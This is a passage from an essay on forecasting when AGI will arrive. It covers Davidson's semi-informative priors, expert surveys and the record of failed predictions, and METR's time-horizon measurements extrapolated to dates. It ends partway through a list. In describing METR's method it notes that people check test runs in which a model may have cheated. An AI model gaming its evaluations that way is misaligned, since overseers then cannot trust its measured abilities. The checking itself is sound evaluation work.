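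The formula also moves the predicted date back by more than a year for each year without AGI. With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1 in 300, the median wait was 299 years in 1956 and 363 years after 64 failures. The median date therefore moves two years later with each failure, because a year has passed and the failure is also evidence that the problem is harder.

#### Choosing the inputs

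The first-trial probability matters most, and Davidson estimated it from the history of other projects. He listed 11 ambitious technologies or discoveries that scientific fields had pursued, which took a median of 75 years. The list left out failures, so he considered 1 in 50 optimistic. His conservative estimate, 1 in 300, gives AGI a 25 percent chance within a century of effort. Inventions that transformed work and society have been so rare that he inferred an upper limit of about 1 in 130. The data on notable mathematical conjectures were better and showed about a 1 in 170 chance of a solution in any given year, but he doubted that conjectures resemble AGI. He called all these arguments weak, preferred a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and took 1 in 300 as his central value.

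Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a useful summary of the report, mistakenly gives the central first-trial probability as 4 percent. That figure is the resulting chance of AGI by 2036. A first-trial probability of 4 percent would raise that chance to 15 percent.

Davidson chose the number of virtual successes by asking what size of update seems sensible. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1 in 100 and the first 100 trials fail. With one virtual success, the chance for the next trial falls to 1 in 200. With ten, it falls only to 1 in 110, which suits someone who was very sure how hard the problem is. With a tenth of a virtual success, it falls to 1 in 1,100, which suits someone who expected AGI to be either very easy or very hard. Davidson preferred values between a half and one.

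The count of years without AGI could start much earlier, since people have tried to automate work since ancient times. But a year in antiquity produced much less new technology than a year in the twentieth century, so early years should count for less. When Davidson weighted the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the whole period before 1956 amounted to only 140 to 220 modern years, and his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 fell from 4 percent to about 3. If every year since 5000 BC counted equally, the chance would be about 0.2 percent.

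Changing the definition of a trial had a larger effect. In one version, a trial is a 1 percent increase in the total years researchers have worked on AI. Davidson chose the first-trial probability so that a field growing at 4.3 percent a year, the average for American research since 1930, would get the same forecast as before. AI was growing at about 11 percent, so it had roughly two and a half times as many trials per year. The 64 years up to 2020 then count as 160 failures and the next 16 years as 40 new attempts. The chance of success in those 16 years becomes 40 / (299 + 160 + 40), or 8 percent.

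In another version, a trial is a 1 percent increase in the computing used to train the largest AI system. That computing had grown even faster, and using it as the measure raised his central estimate to 15 percent, partly because he gave some weight to a later start date. Here the forecaster also has to predict the number of trials. Davidson cautiously assumed that the largest training run in 2036 would cost $100 million, with computing at a hundredth of its 2020 price, which implies about 2,200 times as much computing as GPT-3 used. GPT-5, by the estimate mentioned earlier, used about 170 times as much as GPT-3. Counted in 1 percent steps, that is two-thirds of the assumed increase in about five of the sixteen years.

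Davidson combined the three versions, giving each a starting weight of 30 percent and keeping 10 percent for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then adjusted the weights according to how well each had predicted the years without AGI, which gave an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. Choices he considered extreme but defensible gave between 1 and 18 percent for 2036.

The hope function applies again if AGI may be impossible, and a forecaster who starts out very optimistic can end up more pessimistic than one who starts with moderate doubt. Suppose the forecaster initially gives impossibility a 20 percent probability and counts each calendar year as a trial. If the first-trial probability is 1 in 300, the years without AGI raise the probability of impossibility only to 23 percent. If it is 1 in 10, they raise it to 67 percent, because AGI, if possible, should have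 arrived long ago. Starting at 1 in 10 then gives about a 6 percent chance of AGI by 2036, less than starting at 1 in 50 does.

### Are the attempts alike?

The formula assumes that every trial has the same chance of success. Real research builds on earlier results, so researchers in 1957 had almost no chance of building AGI, while those in 2020 had better ideas and far better computers. Yet in Davidson's basic model, the most likely year for AGI is the first one.

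He accepted that the assumption is false and gave three replies. A forecaster can choose a later start date, such as 1966 if the first ten years were hopeless. This helps only a little, because the chance would not jump from zero in 1966.

He also built models in which researchers must finish several independent parts, either in any order or one after another. For a fair comparison, he kept the chance of AGI in the first century of research the same as in the basic model. The yearly chance then starts very low and climbs to within a factor of two of the basic model's in about 20 to 50 years. With a first-trial probability of 1 in 300 in the basic model, requiring two parts raises the estimate for 2036 from 4.2 to 5.4 percent, and requiring a hundred raises it to 6.9 percent. The estimate rises because these models shift probability from the early years, when success was implausible, to later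 ones.

His last reply was that one can ignore the story about trials and look only at the spread of dates it produces. He argued that any other reasonable spread with the same inputs should give a similar answer for 2036. He admitted that this argument wasn't conclusive and that he had tested only a few alternatives.

These replies deal well with the worry about the early years. But the models agree by 2020 only because they contain no information about how many parts are still missing, which leaves open the possibility that only one is. Davidson's own figures show how much that matters. Suppose we know that three independent parts are still missing after 64 years of work on each. Even with Laplace's generous starting point, each part has only a 20 percent chance of being finished by 2036, so the chance that all three are finished is 0.8 percent by then and 22 percent by 2120. The parts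 of AGI are unlikely to be fully independent, which would raise these chances. Still, knowing what is missing changes the forecast much more than any choice between Davidson's models.

### When progress becomes visible

Davidson described his prior as what a reasonable person would believe after going into isolation in 1956. Each year, this person would learn only how much time, research and computing had gone into AI and whether AGI existed yet, not what AI systems could do.

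The sequencing of the human genome shows how much such a person misses. In Kurzweil's account, biochemists read one ten-thousandth of it in the first year and then doubled their pace every year. After 12 years, someone who knew only that the work was unfinished would use Laplace's rule to estimate a 1 in 14 chance of completion in the next year and a median wait of 13 more years. Someone who knew that the biochemists had read 41 percent and were still doubling their pace would expect them to finish in about 15 months. Once that fraction is known, the 12 unfinished years add almost nothing to the forecast.

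A measure of progress helps only if it tracks the goal. Computing power reached Moravec's figure for the brain on schedule, but AGI didn't follow. No one has a figure for AGI like the 41 percent, so the prior is still somewhat useful as a starting point. But it should carry less weight as the evidence about the systems themselves improves. In 2021 this evidence pointed to a lower chance for the next few years, because the best systems were clearly far from AGI. Davidson suggested that people who could rule out AGI before the end of 2025 should lower his 8 percent estimate for 2036 to 4.6 percent.

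Other evidence can raise the probability. *Forecasting transformative AI*, which came out the same year and drew on much more than the passage of time, estimated about a two-thirds chance of AI powerful enough to transform the world by 2100. Davidson's prior put the chance of AGI by then at 20 percent. The two events are not quite the same, but most of the gap comes from evidence that Davidson deliberately left out of the prior.

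By the end of 2025, the yearly version with a first-trial probability of 1 in 300 gave AGI a 2.9 percent chance of arriving by 2036. It would have given the same figure if AI had made no progress since 1956, because it counts each year without AGI only as a failed trial, including the five years through 2025 in which language models gained new abilities.

*Predicting AGI* (Fallenstein and Mennen, 2013) found a better use for this kind of prior. It tried to predict when people would have a clear idea of how much further progress AGI needs, rather than when AGI would arrive, and compared this moment to an aircraft starting to taxi before takeoff. It used a relative of Laplace's rule, in which the chance of success within a further period depends on how long that period is compared with the time already spent. This suits a stage when nobody can see how much work is left. Once people can see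 it, they should estimate the remaining distance and the speed of progress directly instead of basing the forecast on the time already spent.

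## Expert surveys and the record of past predictions

Unlike Davidson's isolated observer, who hears nobody else's opinion about AI, real forecasters hear many opinions, and some adopt whatever date AI researchers give. That makes sense if researchers know something about the date that other people don't.

### Early predictions

The founders of the field made bad predictions despite their expertise. Alan Turing wrote in 1950 that in about fifty years computers would fool an average judge 30 percent of the time after five minutes of conversation. Simon predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. The same year, the statistician I. J. Good wrote that it was "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, expected in 1967 that people would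 substantially solve the problem of creating AI within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away, though Minsky disputed the quotation.

AI Impacts lists other predicted dates that have passed. In 1970 Good estimated 1993, give or take a decade, based partly on the number of neurons in the brain and the price and speed of electronic components. Moravec wrote in 1978 that hardware equal to a brain would be cheap in ten years, and that machines that think as well as people would then begin to appear if software kept pace. In 2007 Peter Voss expected human-level AI in less than ten years, and probably less than five, because he thought other researchers were taking unnecessarily difficult routes.

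These misses differ in size. Turing was too early by 25 years at most, since judges in Jones and Bergen's five-minute tests took GPT-4.5 for the human most of the time. Ray Solomonoff, who took part in the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, hasn't missed so far, because his predicted range runs from 1996 to 2050. In 1985 he allowed one to fifty years for a general theory of intelligence, and another ten or fifteen for a machine that could solve problems almost as well as people in some technical professions.

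The failed predictions are good evidence against confident predictions of a near date, but weak evidence that forecasters usually predict dates that are too early. Until AGI arrives, a prediction can be proven wrong only by being too early. Suppose AGI will arrive in 2040, and forecasters' dates are spread evenly between 2000 and 2080, so they are right on average. By the end of 2026, about a third of the forecasters will have been proven wrong, all for predicting too early a date. Those who said 2080 are as far off as those who said 2000, but their error won't be apparent until AGI arrives.

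### The poll at Dartmouth in 2006

Many people in the field later became much more cautious. In 2006 Dartmouth College held the AI@50 conference for the workshop's fiftieth anniversary. According to AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*, participants answered an informal poll that included the question "when will computers be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence?" Of those who answered, 41 percent chose "More than 50 years" and 41 percent chose "Never", so at most 18 percent expected it by 2056.

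Nobody knows how many people took part in the poll. Luke Muehlhauser, who later ran the Singularity Institute, pointed out that many were probably college students and some may have thought the question was partly about consciousness. Someone who read it that way and thinks machines will never feel anything could answer "Never" and still expect them to do every office job within twenty years. The question's wording echoes the proposal for the original Dartmouth workshop. *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Moor, 2006) recounts the founders' conjecture that a machine could simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence".

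For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom polled several groups of researchers in 2012 and 2013 on a more practical question, when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave this an even chance by about 2040 to 2050 and a nine in ten chance by 2075. We can't tell how much of the contrast with the Dartmouth poll comes from the wording, because the two polls also reached different people.

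### Ninety-five dates

Polls record opinion at a single moment, whereas Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined predictions from the previous six decades. Their database held 257 predictions about AI that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute had collected from the literature. Only 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human ability.

Stuart Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year:

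- For a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down.
- If the predictor gave a year with a 50 percent probability, he used that year.
- For a group of experts, he used the date of the median expert.
- If the predictor dated only a less capable AI or a superintelligent one, he used that date without adjusting it. The database had few of either, in about equal numbers.

He read the surrounding text to interpret phrases such as "during this century". He also separated 62 predictions by people with relevant expertise, such as AI researchers and software developers, from 33 by journalists, other writers and amateurs.

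The experts' dates were often fifty years apart, and three experts chose dates after 2100. When two dates are fifty years apart, at least one must be wrong by 25 years or more, so a single expert's date is a poor guide even if some experts are very good.

Experts and non-experts made similar predictions. Of the experts' 62 predictions, 21 (34 percent) placed AI 16 to 25 years in the future, compared with 13 of the non-experts' 33 (39 percent). Fifteen predictions in the database had failed by 2012, most of them made before AI lost much of its funding in the 1980s and 1990s. These failed predictions showed the same preference for dates about twenty years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala found no sign that expertise helped, and concluded that people should greatly increase the uncertainty in any AI timeline.

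The advice is sound, but Armstrong and Sotala's evidence about expertise does not fully support their conclusion. With samples this small, the true share of such predictions could easily be 15 percentage points higher among experts than among non-experts. Two groups can also favour the same waiting time but differ in accuracy, as Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged. And taking a single year from each prediction discards information about how sure people were. Solomonoff's range, for example, would be recorded as 2023, the same as a prediction from somebody certain of that year.

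The preference for twenty years is harder to excuse. Forecasters can reasonably keep predicting the same wait if the chance of AGI arriving is the same every year. But a forecaster who always gave AGI an even chance of arriving within the next twenty years would have implied, in 1956, only about a 9 percent chance of reaching 2026 without it. Researchers in each generation may have had their own reasons for the number, but as a group they were far too confident.

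### Why expertise helps so little

Armstrong and Sotala had expected this because of psychological research on which tasks experts do well. Experts judge well when they make the same kind of decision repeatedly, can break the problem into parts and soon learn whether they were right, but poorly when each case is unique and feedback comes late or never.

A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, and after a year can check whether it rained on about 30 percent of the days given a 30 percent chance. An AI researcher who predicts AGI in twenty years can test only two such predictions in a forty-year career. Armstrong and Sotala found only one feature of the task that clearly favours AI forecasters, which is that people expect them to make some errors.

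An AI researcher knows more than a journalist about what current systems can't do and what colleagues are trying next. This should help with a forecast for next year, but much less with one for 2050, because progress by then depends on methods nobody has invented yet, as well as on budgets and politics.

Armstrong and Sotala divide the work remaining before AI into "grind", which takes hard work and money, and "insight", which takes new and unexpected ideas. People are fairly good at predicting how long grind will take. Managers can often estimate the length of a project if they aren't working on it themselves, and even video games, which involve a lot of creative work, seldom miss their release dates by an absurd amount. Insight is much harder to predict, and mathematicians seldom try to say when someone will solve a major problem. Forecasters who expect AI when computers match the brain's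 speed treat the whole problem as grind, and Armstrong and Sotala object that they often don't explain why no new insight is necessary.

Experts can make prediction easier by dividing the problem into smaller questions, training themselves on related questions that have answers, and publishing interim predictions for others to check. Turning their reasoning into an explicit model also helps, because simple models often predict better than the experts who supplied the criteria. Armstrong and Sotala credited Hanson, Kurzweil and Waltz with using such methods, but found that a surprising number of predictors relied only on their feelings.

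### Predicting AGI within one's own lifetime

A popular explanation for early predictions of AGI is that people want to live to see it. On the Extropians list in October 2001, Yudkowsky dismissed the related idea that young people expect faster change. He wrote "So much for that" because Clemmensen, who was in his fifties, had named an earlier date than Yudkowsky had. But a single exception can't refute a loose tendency, since some older people would predict early dates even if most predicted late ones.

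In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor of Wired, proposed that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. He called this the Maes-Garreau law, after Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, and the writer Joel Garreau. Maes had noticed that colleagues who hoped to copy their minds into computers expected this to become possible shortly before they were likely to die. If Kelly was right, a 30-year-old should predict AI in about fifty years, and a 60-year-old in about twenty. The suggestion on the Extropians list implied the reverse, that younger people expect a shorter wait. Clemmensen fits neither pattern, because a man in his fifties could expect to live well beyond 2006.

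Kelly supported his law with a short list of people and their predicted dates, which critics found very unreliable. It gave Bostrom's date as 2004, although he had spread his probability across the twenty-first century and beyond. Yudkowsky's date, 2005, was only the early end of his range. The list gave 2070 for Minsky, but he had also said that AI would most likely take "5 to 500" years. Kelly gave no references, and he left out well-known people who expected superintelligent AI only long after their own deaths. People who expect the Singularity in two hundred years also have less reason to talk about it, so they seldom appear on such lists.

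Armstrong and Sotala tested the law on the 55 predictions for which they could estimate how long the predictor would live. Only 12 of the predicted dates, or 22 percent, fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly from thirty years before that death to thirty years after it, about 17 percent would have fallen that close.

This is good evidence that people don't tend to predict AGI for the last years of their lives. They may still prefer dates within their lifetimes, since anyone who hopes to benefit from AGI would rather have it well before death than just in time. A habit of saying "about twenty years" would also produce dates within the lifetimes of most people under 60, whatever they hope for. Comparing predictors of different ages could separate the two explanations. If people only want to live to see AGI, the young can predict a long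 wait, while the habit leads to the same prediction at every age. Evidence of wishful thinking would be a reason to ignore those predictions, but not to believe that AGI is far away.

### Every task, or every occupation

Surveys can avoid some of these problems by asking researchers who haven't volunteered a prediction. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports on 2,778 AI researchers surveyed in October 2023. AI Impacts asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which it calls high-level machine intelligence. It asked others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation, which it calls full automation of labour. Both definitions concern what machines could do, whether or not anybody uses them that way, and both assume that science continues without disruption.

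The combined forecast gave a 10 percent chance that machines could do every task by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. The chance that they could do every occupation reached 10 percent in 2037 and 50 percent only in 2116. These forecasts are inconsistent because they put the 50 percent date for occupations 69 years after the one for tasks. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task, they can do every occupation.

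Different people answered the questions about tasks and occupations, so few could have noticed the contradiction. AI Impacts also had the occupations group consider particular jobs first, such as surgeon and truck driver. Thinking about a surgeon's whole working day may bring to mind difficulties that the word "task" doesn't. Whatever the reason, a date reported alone in a headline depends as much on which question was asked as on what respondents expect of AI. Both dates also moved earlier after the 2022 survey, by 13 years for tasks and 48 years for occupations.

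Two less obvious choices, how to phrase the question and how to combine the answers, affect the result. Researchers tend to give later dates when asked to state the probability for a given year than when asked to name the year for a given probability. Each respondent supplies only three pairs of a year and a probability (Adamczewski 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*), so the analyst has to use judgement both in fitting a curve to each set of three and in combining the curves into one.

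The second step can change the result by decades. In a group of ten researchers, six might give AGI a constant yearly chance of arriving, with a 50 percent chance that it arrives within twenty years, while the other four are sure it will never come. The median of their ten median dates is twenty years away. If we average their probabilities instead, the group doesn't reach 50 percent for 52 years.

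*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises another concern, that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field. AI Impacts found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which eases concern about bias from factors such as where they work. But this finding doesn't show whether optimists were more likely to respond than pessimists with the same background.

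AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, highlights one result. More than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences estimated when AI would solve a major unsolved mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. Their median answer was about 2054. In the month the results were published, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of these problems, on the equations that describe fluid flow.

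If the median researcher thought the chance was the same each year, an even chance by 2054 implies about a 4 percent chance by September 2026. Even a careful forecaster will occasionally miss by this much, but these researchers knew the subject well, and the announcement came after 21 months instead of thirty years.

### The panel of 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed the same panel regularly since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its 339 experts, along with a group of superforecasters and members of the public. Most of the superforecasters had ranked in the top 2 percent for accuracy in a year of a US government forecasting tournament. Superforecasters keep their advantage for several years on questions about world politics, so they have real skill on that subject at least.

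*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the panel's AGI forecasts, made between 20 April and 11 May 2026 under a demanding definition. A commercially available system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system may cost at most five times as much as the human labour. Panel members gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. They then gave a date, assuming this happens.

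The median expert put the probability at 80 percent and the date at 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80 percent, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20 percent chance that the panel never agrees this century. Multiplying the probabilities by 0.8 to account for this gives a 20 percent chance of agreement by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, so the overall median is about 2057. These figures are approximate because the median answers to different questions need not come from the same person. From May 2026 to 2039, the average daily chance is roughly 1 in 20,000.

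Asking whether a panel will agree avoids an argument about who decides that AGI has arrived, but such questions can cause confusion. In an earlier round, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members to predict what share of the panel would describe AI progress up to 2030 as slow, moderate or rapid. It first presented those shares as probabilities. But someone who is sure that 23 percent of the panel will choose "rapid" sees almost no chance that a majority will. Readers explained the mistake in comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute revised its report.

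The table compares the surveys. None of the events is quite the same as another.

| Who answered, and when | Event | When it becomes as likely as not |
|---|---|---|
| Participants at the Dartmouth anniversary, 2006 | Computers can simulate every aspect of human intelligence | After 2056 or never, for 82% of respondents |
| Several groups of researchers, 2012–2013 | Machines can do most professions as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 |
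| AI researchers, October 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |
| Expert panel, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that affordable AI outperforms strong professionals in every non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

Other forecasters expect a narrower event much sooner. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that AI will probably surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless people deliberately slow it down. AI may need longer to surpass people in every other profession, but hardly 23 years longer if it can speed up its own improvement. Most of the gap between the forecasts therefore comes from disagreement about the pace of progress.

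### Too slow about capabilities

Nobody can yet score forecasts of AGI itself, but forecasts of AI progress over the next year or two can be checked. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts from several groups with actual progress over the 18 months up to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. When they predicted something within six months, it would have been a good forecast to expect it in six to eighteen months.

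| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts on the two tests were higher than most people's, so most people missed by more than he did. He gave AI only a 7 percent chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027. The experts on the panel had given a 60 percent chance that AI would at least help to solve one by 2040. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that AI would make great progress in mathematics, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

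Todd traced his errors to two causes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether it would stay fast, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also expected low test scores to keep rising by about the same number of percentage points, so that a test that had gone from 2 to 4 percent would later go from 10 to 12, but steady progress is closer to a doubling, from 10 to 20.

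Forecasters have erred in both directions. Todd predicted $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, which may prove too high. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now. *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely rapid progress that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, was among the most accurate forecasts, but events have moved only 70 to 90 percent as fast as it predicted.

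The timing of Todd's check slightly exaggerates how much the forecasts underestimated AI progress. Many of them were for the end of 2026, but he scored them in October. AI had already exceeded some forecasts by then, which proved them too low, but forecasts that were too high for October could still come true by December. Predicted AGI dates have the opposite bias, because only the early ones can have been proven wrong so far. The timing can hardly explain the results in mathematics, though, where test scores reached 94 percent instead of the forecast 32.

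A more serious limitation is that the misses have a common cause. If progress unexpectedly speeds up, forecasts of mathematics, programming and revenue all turn out too low. Todd's comparison therefore shows how forecasters handled only one surprise, even though it covers many questions. Superforecasters looked bad in that period but may look good in one where progress slows.

Company leaders also do worse by a stricter standard. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), only one of five prominent predictions had come true by its deadline, which was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. AI didn't make radiologists obsolete by 2021, and in 2025 it didn't write 90 percent of code, join the workforce as independent agents or become smarter than any human. Some of these failed predictions would count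 as nearly right with the extra year that Todd allows. Five predictions are also too few to show how reliable anyone is, especially when they were chosen for their prominence.

### How much to defer

Forecasters in the 1960s and in 2025 could make opposite mistakes because they faced different problems. Simon and Good had to estimate how far away human-level AI was with no record of progress toward it. They saw machines play checkers and prove theorems, but didn't know how much more computing and knowledge everything else would need. Forecasters in 2025 had a detailed record of recent progress and only had to predict the next year or two. Many expected progress to return to its older, slower pace. Some may also have learned caution from the failed predictions of the 1960s, which was reasonable for AGI dates but unhelpful for predicting next year's test scores.

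A forecaster can expect AI to solve hard mathematical problems later than it does and still expect it to do every office job sooner than it will. AI's small effect on employment so far is a reason to take that possibility seriously. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that experts' predicted dates are always too late and make them all earlier.

Accuracy on short-term forecasts doesn't show who is right about AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with people who expected it later. Both groups predicted the 2025 results about equally well. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. People with very different timelines can agree about next year's benchmark scores while disagreeing about how high scores will affect the world.

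Agreement among forecasters deserves less weight than it would if their opinions were independent, because they follow the same news. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* tracks the predictions of a group of named forecasters. In 2023 and 2024 they generally moved their dates for AGI earlier, and in 2025 they generally moved them later. Everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. If ten people revise their dates after the same new model comes out, their revisions reflect only one new piece of evidence.

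The panel's superforecasters have responded to their errors. Among people who answered in both the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, superforecasters raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as experts did. Their median date for AGI is now slightly earlier than the experts'. But both groups' near-term forecasts were still too low. They expected that by the end of 2026 AI would have an 80 percent success rate on software tasks that take people about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed, testers had already measured a model at just over three hours.

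A reader can start from the panel's forecast and correct it for such errors. As calculated above, the panel gives AGI about a 20 percent chance by 2039. If everything takes half as long as the panel expects, that chance rises to about 43 percent. A reader who finds the two forecasts equally plausible would put the chance at 31 percent, and one who gives the faster forecast only a one-in-five chance of being right would put it at about 25 percent. Even a reader who takes Todd's results seriously therefore need not move very far from the panel without other evidence about the pace of progress.

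## Extrapolating measured AI performance to a date

When Yudkowsky felt in 2001 that almost all of the race had been run, nobody could measure how much was left. People on the lists had good records of computer speed, but they knew computers' abilities only through separate milestones, such as reading print or beating Kasparov at chess. These milestones had no common unit, so no one could say how fast AI in general was improving. Forecasters now have a unit for one kind of work, software. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gives successive AI models a large set of software tasks and compares the results with the time people need for the same tasks.

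### The time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the 50 percent time horizon, which is the time a skilled human takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It averages the times of those who succeed. The AI model then attempts each task six times, software scores the attempts, and people check any run in which the model may have cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve that gives the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t:

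P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ).

Here h is the 50 percent horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If k is 1, the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of h and the 99 percent horizon is h divided by 99. A model that completes 40-hour tasks half the time would then complete ten-hour tasks 80 percent of the time, but would reach 99 percent only on tasks of about 24 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks.

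The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the AI works on them, and AI is usually several times faster than people on the tasks it completes. The horizon also doesn't show how much results vary among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes when METR first tested it. Of the tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

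Understanding AI, a newsletter, lists the rounded 50 percent horizons of successive leading models:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The horizon's estimated doubling time depends on the starting year. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the collection from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the trend. It found that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

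By May the tasks had become too easy for the best models, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented a new assessment that included much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase per year.

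### From three hours to a year of work

The extrapolation uses the same formula as the old hardware forecasts, with task length in place of computer speed. In the spring of 2026 the best measured 80 percent horizon was about three hours. Suppose AI needs to complete tasks that take a person a working year, or 2,000 hours. The horizon must then double log₂(2,000 / 3), or about 9.4, times. At four months per doubling, this takes 37.5 months, so the horizon reaches a working year in mid-2029.

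Nobody has measured how long a task AI must be able to complete before it can replace a programmer, let alone everyone else. The table therefore varies both this required horizon and the doubling time, starting from a three-hour horizon in April 2026.

| Required 80% horizon | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | September 2027 | March 2028 | September 2029 |
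| A working year (2,000 hours) | August 2028 | Mid-2029 | October 2031 |
| Three working years | January 2029 | December 2029 | September 2032 |
| Ten working years | June 2029 | July 2030 | September 2033 |

At four months per doubling, a tenfold error in the required horizon moves the date by only 13 months. If doubling slows to the seven-month pace of 2019 to 2025, the date for a working year moves 28 months later. All twelve dates fall within six years, but the range is this narrow because the projections assume that growth stays exponential and that some finite horizon is enough.

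Small changes in the doubling time add up. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the last, AI reaches a working year in May 2028. In theory, infinitely many doublings would then fit into 40 months, as in Yudkowsky's 2001 series. If each doubling instead takes 10 percent longer than the last, the date is February 2031.

### AI that speeds up AI research

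The doublings could get shorter because AI now does some AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct attempt to measure this effect. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no bottleneck that would stop it. Mowshowitz added that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement (RSI), the process Yudkowsky expected from a seed AI, less than a year away.

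Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The time horizon also shows no comparable jump. It was doubling every 89 days from 2024 to early 2026, and the November figure of 3.6 months is, if anything, slower. The two measurements cover different models and tasks, so they don't contradict each other. But a forecast that starts from today's doubling time already includes the help that AI gives now, so a forecaster should add only the help still to come.

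Davidson, whose 2021 prior gave AGI an 8 percent chance by 2036, was among those persuaded by the assessment. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) wrote that AI was already much better at research than he had realised and was improving faster, so he now expects AI to take over AI research sooner. He was less sure that progress would then keep accelerating. For that to happen, better AI has to provide more research labour, the labour has to produce more results even with a fixed supply of computers, and the results have to make AI better still. He thought the doubled pace ruled out some economists' view that a shortage of computing for experiments would cancel the benefit of extra labour from the start. The shortage could still become serious later.

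### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project combines these trends in a mathematical model. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, which exists once a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They gave four main reasons:

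- They switched to METR's enlarged set of tasks.
- They added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.
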